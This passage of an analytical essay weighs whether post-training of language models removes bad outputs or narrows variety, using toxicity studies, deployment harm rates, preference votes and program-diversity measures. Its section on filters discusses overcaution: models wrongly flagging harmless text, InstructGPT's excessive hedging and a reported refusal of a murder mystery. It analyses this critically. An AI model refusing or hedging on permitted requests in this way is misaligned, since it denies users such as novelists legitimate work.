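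Most of the post-trained versions likewise repeated less and invented more than their base models. The exception was Llama 3 70B, whose post-trained version more often stopped early or changed the subject. Random sampling, which reduces loops, also increased invented items. Judged by truth, a fluent invention is as bad as a repeated item, and it is harder for a reader to spot. A drop in obviously broken text is therefore weak evidence that the total amount of bad text has fallen by as much.

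Premise 1 is easy to support with samples that are long, untruncated or drawn from a bare prompt, but much harder to support with short samples, mild truncation and a prompt that makes the task clear. Adding Lin and colleagues' worked examples to the prompt was enough to bring the base Llama 2 70B level with its post-trained version. Bad text is common in base-model output, but the share that post-training has to remove depends on these choices.

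Sampling settings also affect measurements of diversity. An improbable token adds a new word sequence to the count, even when it is gibberish. Ten worthless outputs stuck in ten different loops may look far apart in meaning. A researcher who compares a base model with a post-trained model, sampling both at a temperature of 1 without truncation, may therefore credit post-training with removing bad text that a top-p of 0.9 would have prevented.

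## Rare harmful outputs and the case for removing them

A looping or incoherent answer wastes a reader's time, but most readers can see that it is broken and ask again. Asking again doesn't undo the harm if the first answer encouraged someone to hurt themselves or showed a child a racial slur. Harmful text therefore supports premise 2, that removing bad outputs is what an assistant is for, much more strongly than dull or garbled text does.

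### Why a small rate can matter

Suppose that one reply in 100,000 is harmful, and that the only way to prevent it makes every other reply slightly duller. Preventing it is worthwhile if one harmful reply is worse than about 100,000 slightly duller ones. That is easy to accept if the harmful reply is advice that leads to an injury, but not if it is a swear word in a short story. People call both "harmful", so the strength of the argument depends on what they count as harmful.

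Consent also matters. Someone who asks for a birthday poem has not agreed to the risk of receiving abusive text, and neither has a customer who reads a message that a company's software wrote. A novelist who knowingly uses a base model to draft a villain's lines has accepted that risk. This difference in consent supports removing harmful text by default more than removing it for everyone.

Even a low rate of harmful replies produces many of them when a model answers enough requests. At a billion replies a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 harmful replies a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give a smaller example, in which a million daily requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, produce one such reply a day on average. A developer who tests a few thousand prompts will probably see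 none, which is why Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that failures can first appear after release.

Rates measured in a real product are of this order. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used a language model to grade replies from about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4, a post-trained model (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The grader found hateful content in 39.0 of every 100,000 replies and unsafe assistance involving self-harm in 3.7. At those rates, one billion replies would include 390,000 and 37,000 such cases, respectively.

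The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the rates may not hold for all traffic. Rates this low are also sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If the grader flagged 2 harmless replies in every 100,000, more than half of the 3.7 self-harm cases would be false alarms.

### Toxicity before and after post-training

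These figures describe a finished assistant. To find out what post-training removed, researchers have to give the same prompts to a base model and its post-trained version. The usual method comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020), a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. A model continues each opening, and Perspective, a classifier from Google, scores the continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. Researchers commonly count a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

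In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the test on the smallest version of GPT-2, using part of the dataset. They sampled one continuation of up to 20 tokens per prompt, with top-p truncation at 0.9. About 4.2% of the continuations of harmless prompts were toxic. So truncation alone did not remove the problem, which makes sense because an insult can be a very probable next word.

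Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested two base models and their post-trained versions. They gave the models harmless and toxic openings from the DecodingTrust collection and scored the continuations with Perspective. The table gives what they call the "toxicity probability".

| Model | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
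| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.33% | 98.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 2.58% | 62.79% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.67% | 99.50% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 4.67% | 79.26% |

On harmless openings, post-training cut the reported toxicity probability by a factor of nearly eight for Llama and nearly five for Mistral. The paper defines this measure as an average toxicity score, but that can't be right, because the average for base Mistral on toxic openings would be 0.995, while the paper gives its highest score as 0.86. The percentages are more likely the share of openings that led to a toxic continuation. If the test drew several continuations per opening and counted an opening when any of them was toxic, the share of toxic outputs would be lower. The table is therefore good evidence for comparing the base and post-trained versions of a model, but poor evidence for how much of a base model's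 variety is toxic.

### The tone of the prompt

The tone of the prompt affected toxicity more than post-training did. The post-trained Llama produced toxic text three times as often when continuing toxic prompts as the base Llama did when continuing harmless ones. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu read some of the most toxic outputs and judged that every one depended on its prompt. The kind of abuse in the prompt often carried over into the continuation.

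Base models mirror tone in this way because an abusive opening most likely comes from an abusive document. Mirroring doesn't explain the toxic continuations of harmless openings. Those presumably occur because some hostile web pages begin politely.

A base model therefore has no single rate of toxicity, because the rate depends on the prompts it receives. If 1% of users' prompts were like the toxic openings and the rest like the harmless ones, the figures for Llama would average 21.1% before post-training and 3.2% after it. If half of the prompts were toxic, they would average 59.5% and 32.7%. Post-training would seem to cut toxicity by a factor of 6.6 in the first case and only 1.8 in the second, although the models are the same.

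Mirroring also complicates the point about consent. Someone who types abuse is partly responsible for the abuse that comes back. But a moderator who pastes in a threatening message to ask for advice also supplies a toxic prompt, and doesn't want a continuation in the same style. A post-trained model can treat the message as material for a task, which shows a better understanding of the prompt as well as more politeness.

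### What remains after post-training

The same post-trained Llama 3.1 8B still often produces toxic text on some prompts, so the 2.58% doesn't show that post-training removes nearly all harmful outputs. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) had the model continue 4,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups in which the hostility is mostly implied. Perspective scored 39.5% of its outputs as toxic, and three other post-trained models had rates between 33.7% and 38.3%. This was a deliberate stress test, so the rates are far higher than ordinary users would see. Measuring how much toxic text post-training had removed would also require the base models' scores on the same prompts.

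Angell and colleagues looked for rarer failures, using 313 requests for harmful help. When the post-trained Llama answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For the post-trained Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

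The higher figures are less alarming than they look, because a request can count towards the 74.0% even if the model handles it safely 9,999 times out of 10,000. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one in 10,000 attempts is about 63%. Post-training can make such answers very rare, but it can't reduce their probability to exactly zero, because the temperature formula gives every token a positive probability, however low its score. Only truncation or a separate filter can rule out an output completely.

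Rates also don't fall steadily from one model to the next. In Williams and colleagues' data, hateful replies per 100,000 went from 11.4 for GPT-5 to 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0 for the three later versions they studied. Changes in what users asked may explain part of this, since rates often varied considerably within a single version.

Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, yet it would happen around 100 times in a billion conversations. Such rates also depend on the prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which measured overlong and repetitive answers, treats the probability of a severe output as a property of the model and the prompts together. A developer can therefore report that harmful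 outputs are rare on certain prompts, but not that they never occur.

### Removing harmful text without narrowing the rest

Removing harmful outputs doesn't have to make an assistant less varied on harmless requests, because harm is a property of particular outputs. If three of a hundred stories about quarrelling neighbours contain slurs, those three can be removed, and the other 97 will differ from each other as much as before.

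The same is true of probabilities. Suppose a fifth of a model's responses to a prompt are harmful, and that they are as varied as the harmless ones. Suppression removes the harmful responses and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, which lowers the entropy of the whole response by about 0.7 bits. That is less than 1% of the 100 to 230 bits that a 100-token response loses at the rates Yang and colleagues measured.

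Developers can't simply delete responses from a neural network. The same parameters produce harmful and harmless text, so training against harmful text may also change the harmless text. This raises the question of how selective a practical method can be.

Zhang, Jiang and Zou found that the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B often wrote toxic text but was very good at recognising it. In a labelled sample, it flagged every toxic sentence and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. To create training data, they had the model check its own sentences as it wrote and rewrite those it classified as toxic. They then applied preference optimisation to favour the rewrites. On the ToxiGen prompts, the share of toxic outputs fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for this model and from 33.7% to 8.0% for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

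They also reported perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is to a language model. It rose in three of the four models they trained, for example from 1.85 to 4.44 in Llama 3.1 8B, and fell slightly in the fourth. The increases suggest that those three models weren't just repeating a few safe phrases. But perplexity also rises when text becomes clumsy, and the paper treats lower values as a sign of better quality, so these results can't establish that the harmless outputs kept their variety.

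Surana and colleagues tested a method called DExperts, which leaves the main model unchanged and adjusts its probabilities at each step. It uses two helper models, one trained on non-toxic comments and one on toxic comments:

$$P(y_t) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y_t)\left(\frac{P_{\text{non-toxic}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{toxic}}(y_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A word becomes less likely if the toxic helper favours it more than the non-toxic helper does. If the ratio of the two helpers' probabilities is the same for two harmless words, their likelihood relative to each other doesn't change. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The share of GPT-2's continuations that were toxic fell from 4.2% to zero on the web openings, but 1.5% were still toxic on ToxiGen prompts.

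However, the adjustment made text repetitive in early trials, so the researchers reduced $\alpha$ from 2.0 to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty. Each output also took about ten times as long to generate. Selective removal is possible in principle, but applying a method more strongly can still damage harmless text.

### When filters remove too much

Critics of heavy filtering can accept all of this and still object that no classifier draws the line exactly. Developers have to choose a margin, and the reasons for treating harm as special also push them towards a wide one. Suppose that letting a harmful text through is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If a text has probability $p$ of being harmful, blocking it is the better choice when

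$$100\,p > 1 - p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{1}{101} \approx 0.01$$

By this rule, the developer should block a text that is 98% likely to be harmless. That may be right for instructions that could get someone killed, but applying the same rule to coarse language removes a great deal of ordinary writing to prevent very little harm.

Surana and colleagues note that a simple filter that blocks the word "kill" also blocks a discussion of killing cancer cells. Perspective, the classifier that most of these studies rely on, is less crude but has its own biases. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu cite research that found it scores German text as more toxic, and they acknowledge that people might judge some flagged outputs less harshly. So some of the apparently toxic text that post-training removes may have been harmless.

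Language models vary widely in how often they make this mistake. In the same test of recognising toxicity, the post-trained Llama 2 7B wrongly flagged 46.4% of harmless sentences, Phi-3.5-mini flagged 19.5%, and Qwen2.5 7B flagged 3.7%. Llama 2's high rate fits the murder-mystery refusal that Lin and colleagues reported.

It seems a model can catch harmful text without flagging much harmless text. Llama 2 flagged nearly half of the harmless sentences and missed 0.7% of the toxic ones, whereas the later Llama 3.1 8B flagged only 1.1% of the harmless sentences and missed no toxic ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 53.2%, so post-training greatly improved its ability to tell the two apart. But this test only asked models to label sentences, and a model that labels well may still be too cautious when it writes.

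Even a 1.1% error rate can remove more harmless text than harmful text, because harmful text is rare. Suppose that 300 of every 100,000 replies are harmful, which is close to the total for all the content categories that Williams and colleagues tracked. A filter that caught all 300 and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the rest would also block about 1,100 harmless replies, nearly four for every harmful one. (The 1.1% comes from sentences about minority groups, which are probably harder to judge than most replies, so a filter might do better on ordinary traffic.)

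The average error rate also doesn't show which users lose harmless text. Errors are likely to cluster where harmless writing resembles abuse, as in a murderer's monologue, friendly swearing between teammates, or a dialect where a word outsiders find offensive is an ordinary greeting. ToxiGen's statements about groups test such cases poorly, because the same words can be an insult or a joke depending on who says them to whom. If the people or models that judge responses during post-training make these mistakes, the assistant learns to avoid such writing altogether. A crime novelist could then lose much of what she needs from the model, even if the error rate over all replies stayed near 1%.

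## What human preference for post-trained outputs does and does not show

Most requests carry little risk of harm. For these, the main evidence for premise 2 is that people voting between a base model's response and a post-trained model's choose the latter by a wide margin. This supports premise 2 if they are rejecting bad outputs, but less so if they are choosing longer answers, a friendlier tone or more familiar prose.

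### The InstructGPT votes

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran the original comparison of base and post-trained outputs in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, by applying supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time.

InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who had passed a screening test of how well they recognised sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. Pairs of raters agreed on the better response about 73% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the test or produced any training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the screening doesn't explain the result.

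Customers typed the prompts into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. About 46% of the prompts asked the model to write something, such as a short story, and another 11% asked for ideas. So more than half were open-ended requests, the kind for which critics reject premise 4.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. When GPT-3 received a few-shot prompt, they still preferred InstructGPT in 71%. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3.

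The customers had written most of these prompts for early versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. The few-shot prompt did less to make the comparison fair to GPT-3. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good few-shot prompts, and the team used the one with the highest reward model score. A better prompt might have helped GPT-3 more, as a later prompt by Lin and colleagues helped Llama 2 70B.

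In a more recent human comparison, the winner depended on the criterion. West and Potts ran a small poetry contest in which judges found the base model's poems the most original and those of post-trained models the most pleasant.

### What the raters were rewarding

People prefer post-trained outputs in large part because they stay on task. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Raters found that InstructGPT more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the few-shot prompt, which mainly showed it what kind of text to write.

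Learning to treat a prompt as a request can't fully explain the preference, because raters also preferred InstructGPT's outputs in 73% of comparisons with a version of GPT-3 that had already learned this from supervised fine-tuning alone.

Correctness mattered as well. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the response should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter model suggests that knowledge wasn't decisive, since a model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size usually stores much less of it.

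Length is harder to separate from quality. In the original data of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the response built to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and human raters chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then brought raters back to judge the same pairs with the length difference reversed. If $Q$ is the effect of quality on the vote and $L$ the effect of length, the better response's share of the vote is

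$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

As a hypothetical example, if the share fell from 67% to 57%, length would contribute 5 points and quality 12. *JudgmentBench* warns against treating $L$ as pure bias, because a longer response may contain more useful analysis and rewriting a response to a new length can change its quality.

The effect of length also differs between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined human preference data in which chosen and rejected responses had nearly the same average length (956 and 940 characters). In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which studied answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to score lower on the qualities that matter for safety, so votes in that study were a poor guide to which answers an assistant should avoid.

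Tone had a small effect in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, where chosen responses were slightly more joyful and loving and rejected ones slightly angrier. Raters' instructions can also shape tone. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward humility about what the model knows, and they suspect this is why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, it answered a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin by saying that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

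Researchers can hold some of these causes fixed. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs of creative texts matched for length and free of grammatical and factual errors. Professional evaluators scored each text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The dataset keeps a pair only if at least two of three evaluators agreed and the scores differed by at least one point. This makes the preferences more reliable but discards near-ties, which requests with many good answers tend to produce.

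### What a pairwise vote measures

None of these comparisons asked people whether they wanted a narrower assistant. A vote couldn't easily answer that, because it compares one response from each model. Let $w(y, y')$ be the probability that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. Model A's expected share of the vote against model B is

$$W(A,B) = \sum_{y}\sum_{y'} p_A(y)\, p_B(y')\, w(y, y')$$

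Human preference votes don't compare model A's responses with each other, so A's score doesn't drop if it gives similar responses each time. The votes roughly measure the expected quality of a single response.

Suppose model A gives the same good story ten times, while model B gives ten different stories, each of which loses to A's by 45 votes to 55. A wins every comparison, but a reader who wants five story ideas can get them from B, while A will give her only one, however often she asks.

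She may also find a story she likes better. Reward models commonly assume that a response's chance of winning is proportional to a weight. If A's story has a weight of 11 and each of B's a weight of 9, A's beats any one of B's with probability 11/20, or 55%. If the reader compares A's story with five of B's at once and the same rule applies, A's is her favourite with probability

$$\frac{11}{11 + 5 \times 9} \approx 0.20$$

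So she prefers one of B's stories about four times in five, although each of those stories would lose a vote. The rule is a simplification, because a reader who dislikes one of B's stories may dislike the others for the same reason.

Model A is exaggerated, but not wildly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold.

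A 45–55 result is also close to a tie. Reliably distinguishing it from one takes several hundred votes, since even with 385 the margin of error is about 5 points. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. When they had first called one response only "slightly better", their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" pairs. So B's stories might be no worse than A's.

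Neither showing raters more responses at once nor changing the question solves the problem. For InstructGPT's training data, each rater ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, but four copies of the best response would have tied for first place. Raters in *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) had to choose the more creative response and ignore length, but they still compared one response with another.

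Zhang, Yu and colleagues came closer to testing narrowness by showing people two outputs from the same method and asking how different they were. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), jokes from ordinary requests averaged 1.83 and stories 2.74. These ratings confirm that readers notice repetition, but they don't show how much readers mind it.

Failures as rare as the hateful replies in OpenAI's ChatGPT data also barely affect votes, because a thousand comparisons would probably include none of them. The argument for removing such replies is that they do harm.

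### A taste for the familiar

A more troubling possibility is that raters mark down good responses for being unusual. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this *typicality bias*. They model the reward that a response $y$ earns from raters as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the response really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability for it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A base model gives typical text a high probability, so a positive $\alpha$ means that raters favour typical responses among equally useful ones.

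To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how probable each response was, per token, under two large base models. People tended to find the more probable response more helpful, with an $\alpha$ of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for the other. A response that was one standard deviation more probable than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

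This is good evidence that typicality and votes are correlated, but weaker evidence that people prefer familiar text regardless of its quality. The pairs are matched only on correctness, and a factually correct response can still be clumsy or rambling, improbable under a base model, and deservedly unpopular. Length may also contribute, because model text tends to become more predictable as it goes on. A longer response can therefore have a higher average probability per token, and raters may like it for its length.

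Zhang, Yu and colleagues also checked four more preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, and the low end is barely better than chance. The lowest rates came from summaries that people had judged. These tests didn't control for correctness, so some of the preferred responses may simply have been better. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers have often assumed that text more probable under a model of human writing is also better.

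That link does not hold at the extremes. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had people rate responses across a wide range of probabilities, and ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell. A constant positive $\alpha$ can't describe both the rise and the fall, so it should apply only to ordinary, readable text.

The step from the votes to a narrower model needs care as well. Under the standard RLHF objective, the best possible trained model is

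$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Among equally useful responses only the first factor matters. With a $\gamma$ of 2, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable.

The estimate of 0.57 has to be divided by response length before it goes into this formula, because it refers to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For 100-token responses, this gives 0.0057. With the $\beta$ of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, $\gamma$ is then about 1.3, compared with 29.5 for the uncorrected figure. An exponent of 1.3 is similar to a temperature of 0.78 applied to whole responses, which would have a noticeable effect but come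 nowhere near reducing a model to one story. The calculation is rough, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from different projects, but it suggests that typicality bias may be less central to the narrowing than Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue.

Narrower outputs may also have other causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and people called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. That looks more like the influence of particular texts than of a general taste for the familiar. Still, if typicality bias is real, collecting more votes won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve raters' preference for conventional responses.

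### When models do the voting

Human votes are expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge, as Lin and colleagues and Ono Filho did. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade poems, stories and jokes. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) used four models as judges because a full human study would have cost too much, and compared their judgments with those of nine people. One judge ranked the text generators much as the people did, with a correlation of 0.67, while another barely agreed with them. The paper recommends pairing such judges with separate measures of diversity, since the judges also assess samples one at a time.

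Model judges share some human preferences and exaggerate others. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, though two small models favoured them slightly less than people. When people called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. Judges also tended to favour whichever response came first. Model judges also favour typical text. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, and there it preferred the more probable response in 57.5% to 60.2% of pairs.

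For creative writing, *LitBench* (2025) noted that nobody had systematically tested how well model judges agree with people. A high score from a model judge is therefore weaker evidence of what readers prefer than a human vote is, and neither measures what readers would think of the tenth story in the same style.

### One user, one response

Defenders of the quality-control view can reply that most users see only one response. Someone who asks for a polite email wants one good email, so the expected quality of a single response is the right thing to measure for that user. The instructions to InstructGPT's raters fit this situation well, because in borderline cases raters had to ask themselves which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant" helping them with the task.

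The reader who wants five story ideas can also ask for all five in a single request. One of the sample prompts in Ouyang and colleagues asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Raters can then see repetition within the response and mark it down. In tests by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, asking for several items at once raised the average diversity of meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 30.0 to 58.8 for jokes. The increase was smaller for stories (22.2 to 29.6) and poems (11.4 to 18.3). Their remedy, which also asks the model to state each item's probability, did better still, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it performed about as well as a plain request for a list, or worse.

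The reply holds for many requests, but not for a user who asks again because she didn't like the first answer, since a model that produces only one story for a prompt will give her the same story again. It also doesn't account for people who read the work of many users. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Each writer benefited from seeing one good response, and only someone who read several of the stories would have noticed the loss of variety.

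Premise 2 holds despite these objections, as long as "bad" is defined independently of the vote. People clearly want an assistant that does the task, follows instructions and doesn't invent facts, and InstructGPT's raters could see those improvements directly. But this doesn't show that every response that tends to lose a vote is a bad output that training should remove. B's ten stories all lose even though they are good, so a developer who treated them as failures would discard ten good stories and keep one.

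## Counting diversity only among acceptable outputs

Votes don't capture variety. Most diversity scores do, but they ignore quality and so reward gibberish. For example, thirty-two strings of random characters would get close to the maximum score on a count of distinct character sequences.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this problem with real models in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They had several Llama 3.1 models write programs, then used CodeBERTScore, a neural network that compares pieces of code, to measure how much the programs differed. The base 8B model scored highest, although very few of its programs ran. It also scored higher than the post-trained versions when diversity was measured using vectors from another code model, CodeLlama. When GPT-4o-mini judged similarity instead, the scores mostly followed the temperature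 setting and didn't seem to reflect quality.

How reliable a diversity measure is depends on what it compares and how poor the text is. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) tested measures on sets of sentences about given concepts. Measures of wording were reliable for good sentences but often failed on poor ones, whereas measures of meaning were reliable for both. Perhaps even a poor sentence usually has some meaning to compare, while a broken program may have none.

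### The measure

Shypula and colleagues propose counting only the variety that someone could use, which they call *effective semantic diversity*. It needs two functions. The validity function $V(g)$ is 1 if an output $g$ meets a quality standard and 0 if it doesn't. The meaning function $S(g)$ assigns a meaning to each output, and two outputs count as duplicates if they have the same one. For $K$ outputs to one prompt, the score is

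$$\mathrm{Div}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\left|\{S(g) : V(g) = 1\}\right|}{K}$$

The top line is the number of different meanings among the valid outputs. The bottom line counts every output, so failures lower the score.

Suppose a base model produces 32 outputs, of which 8 are valid, each with a different meaning. It scores 8/32, or 0.25. A post-trained model also produces 32 outputs, of which 30 are valid, but these have only 12 different meanings, so it scores 12/32, or 0.375. The post-trained model scores higher even though 18 of its valid outputs are repeats and none of the base model's are.

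That verdict is right for someone who draws 32 outputs and discards the failures and duplicates, because she is left with 12 ideas instead of 8. It may be wrong for someone who can draw more. If the post-trained model never produces more than those 12 ideas, and the base model keeps producing new ones at the same rate, the base model reaches 12 ideas after 48 outputs and 25 after 100. Shypula and colleagues used 32 outputs throughout, and they leave open whether some kinds of model stop producing new programs sooner than others.

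### Results for programs

They chose programs because a computer can check both validity and meaning. They took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the goal from each, leaving only a description of the input. One task supplies rows of four real numbers and asks for a function that processes them, without specifying how. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and produces output. Two programs have the same meaning if they give the same outputs on the test inputs. A function that adds up the numbers therefore differs in meaning from one that finds the largest, but two functions that compute the same sum with different code do not.

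The study covered 19 models. Four were base models (Llama 2 7B and 70B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B), and the other 15 were post-trained versions of them from Meta or the Tülu series. Each model wrote 32 programs per task under each of three prompts. One prompt gave only the task, another added two worked examples, and the third also asked the model to describe its function before writing it.

Shypula and colleagues report differences as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. In the table, a positive number means the second group scored higher. "Preference-tuned" covers models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, and "structure" is the shape of the code, such as whether it uses a loop or recursion.

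| Comparison | Share valid | Meaning | Structure | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, then post-trained | 1.33 | 1.34 | −1.10 | −0.47 |
| SFT, then preference-tuned | 0.97 | 0.77 | −1.30 | −0.83 |
| SFT, then preference-tuned, valid programs only | n/a | −1.31 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

In the first two rows, "meaning" refers to effective semantic diversity. Post-trained models produced more distinct working programs than base models, although their code was more alike in structure and wording. This supports the quality-control view, since users get more usable variety.

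The last row is less favourable because, among working programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than models with only supervised fine-tuning. The gap was largest for reinforcement learning, with a $d$ of −3.12. Preference-tuned models still scored higher overall because many more of their programs worked.

The last row also complicates one of the paper's main claims, that preference tuning reduces variety of form but preserves variety of content. Among working programs, meaning became less varied, while the differences in structure and wording were too small to distinguish from chance.

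The large $d$ of −3.12 doesn't measure how many distinct programs disappeared. Each model's score is an average over 108 tasks, so scores vary little and even a small gap can be several standard deviations wide. The comparison rests on only nine pairs of scores, from three Tülu 3 models trained with reinforcement learning and tested with three prompts each. All nine differences went in the same direction, which is the most consistent result nine pairs can give. Because these comparisons start from fine-tuned models, they can't show how much the full training from base model to assistant narrowed the range of working programs. Measuring that requires splitting the lost diversity into the part due to bad outputs and the part that remains among good ones.

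### How little "valid" requires

A program can pass the validity test and still be worthless. For example, a set of 32 functions that ignore their input and return the numbers 1 to 32 would get a perfect score of 1.0, because each function runs and gives a different output. A pointless set of programs can therefore score as high as an inventive one, though nothing suggests that the models produced such a set.

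Shypula and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stricter rule that a program had to return a list of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers. They stated the rule in the prompt. The advantage of post-trained over base models hardly changed, with a $d$ of 1.27, so the result doesn't depend on accepting any output. But the new rule tests whether a model follows a format, which post-training teaches directly, and a program can obey it without being useful.

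The meaning function is also limited because it compares only what programs return, so two programs that sort a list by different methods count as duplicates. If a task has one correct output for each input, all correct programs have the same meaning, and a model that writes 32 of them can't score above 1/32. The measure therefore misses the variety of correct methods that makes repeated attempts at a problem worthwhile.

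*How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (2025) instead compares solutions by algorithm and finds that model-written solutions vary little. Mixing solutions from different models increased the variety, as did temperatures above 1, though fewer programs work correctly at those temperatures. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, since writing programs for many purposes is a different skill from finding many ways to achieve one purpose.

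### An error in the pairwise formula

For the comparison of valid programs only, Shypula and colleagues needed a different formula. In the 32-output example, the base model has 8 valid outputs and the post-trained model has 30. Dividing distinct meanings by valid outputs would give 8/8 and 12/30, but the larger group has had far more chances to repeat itself. They therefore compare outputs two at a time and take the average distance:

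$$\mathrm{Div}_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{j<k} d(g_j, g_k)$$

Here $d$, which is unrelated to Cohen's $d$, is 1 if the two outputs count as different and 0 if they don't. Unlike the count, this version also depends on how evenly a model's outputs are spread over its meanings. If the post-trained model's 30 valid outputs are spread as evenly as possible over the 12 meanings, about 94% of pairs differ. If one meaning accounts for 19 of the 30 and the other 11 appear once each, 61% do. The count is 12 in both cases, although in the second the model is much closer to giving everyone the same answer.

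As printed in the paper's main text, the definition of $d$ has a flaw. The distance is 0 when both outputs are invalid, 0 when both are valid with the same meaning, and 1 otherwise. "Otherwise" includes a pair with one valid and one invalid output. Take a model that writes the same working program 32 times. It scores 0, as it should. Now replace 16 of those programs with failures. There are 496 pairs in all, and $16 \times 16 = 256$ of them combine a working program with a failure, so the score becomes

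$$\frac{256}{496} \approx 0.52$$

Breaking half of the programs has raised the model's "effective" diversity from 0 to 0.52. An appendix instead defines the distance as 0 if either output is invalid, which gives both sets a score of 0. That definition matches the measure's stated purpose, so the one in the main text is probably a mistake. It shouldn't affect the results for programs. According to the paper, most of them use the count, and they use the pairwise formula for sets of valid programs.

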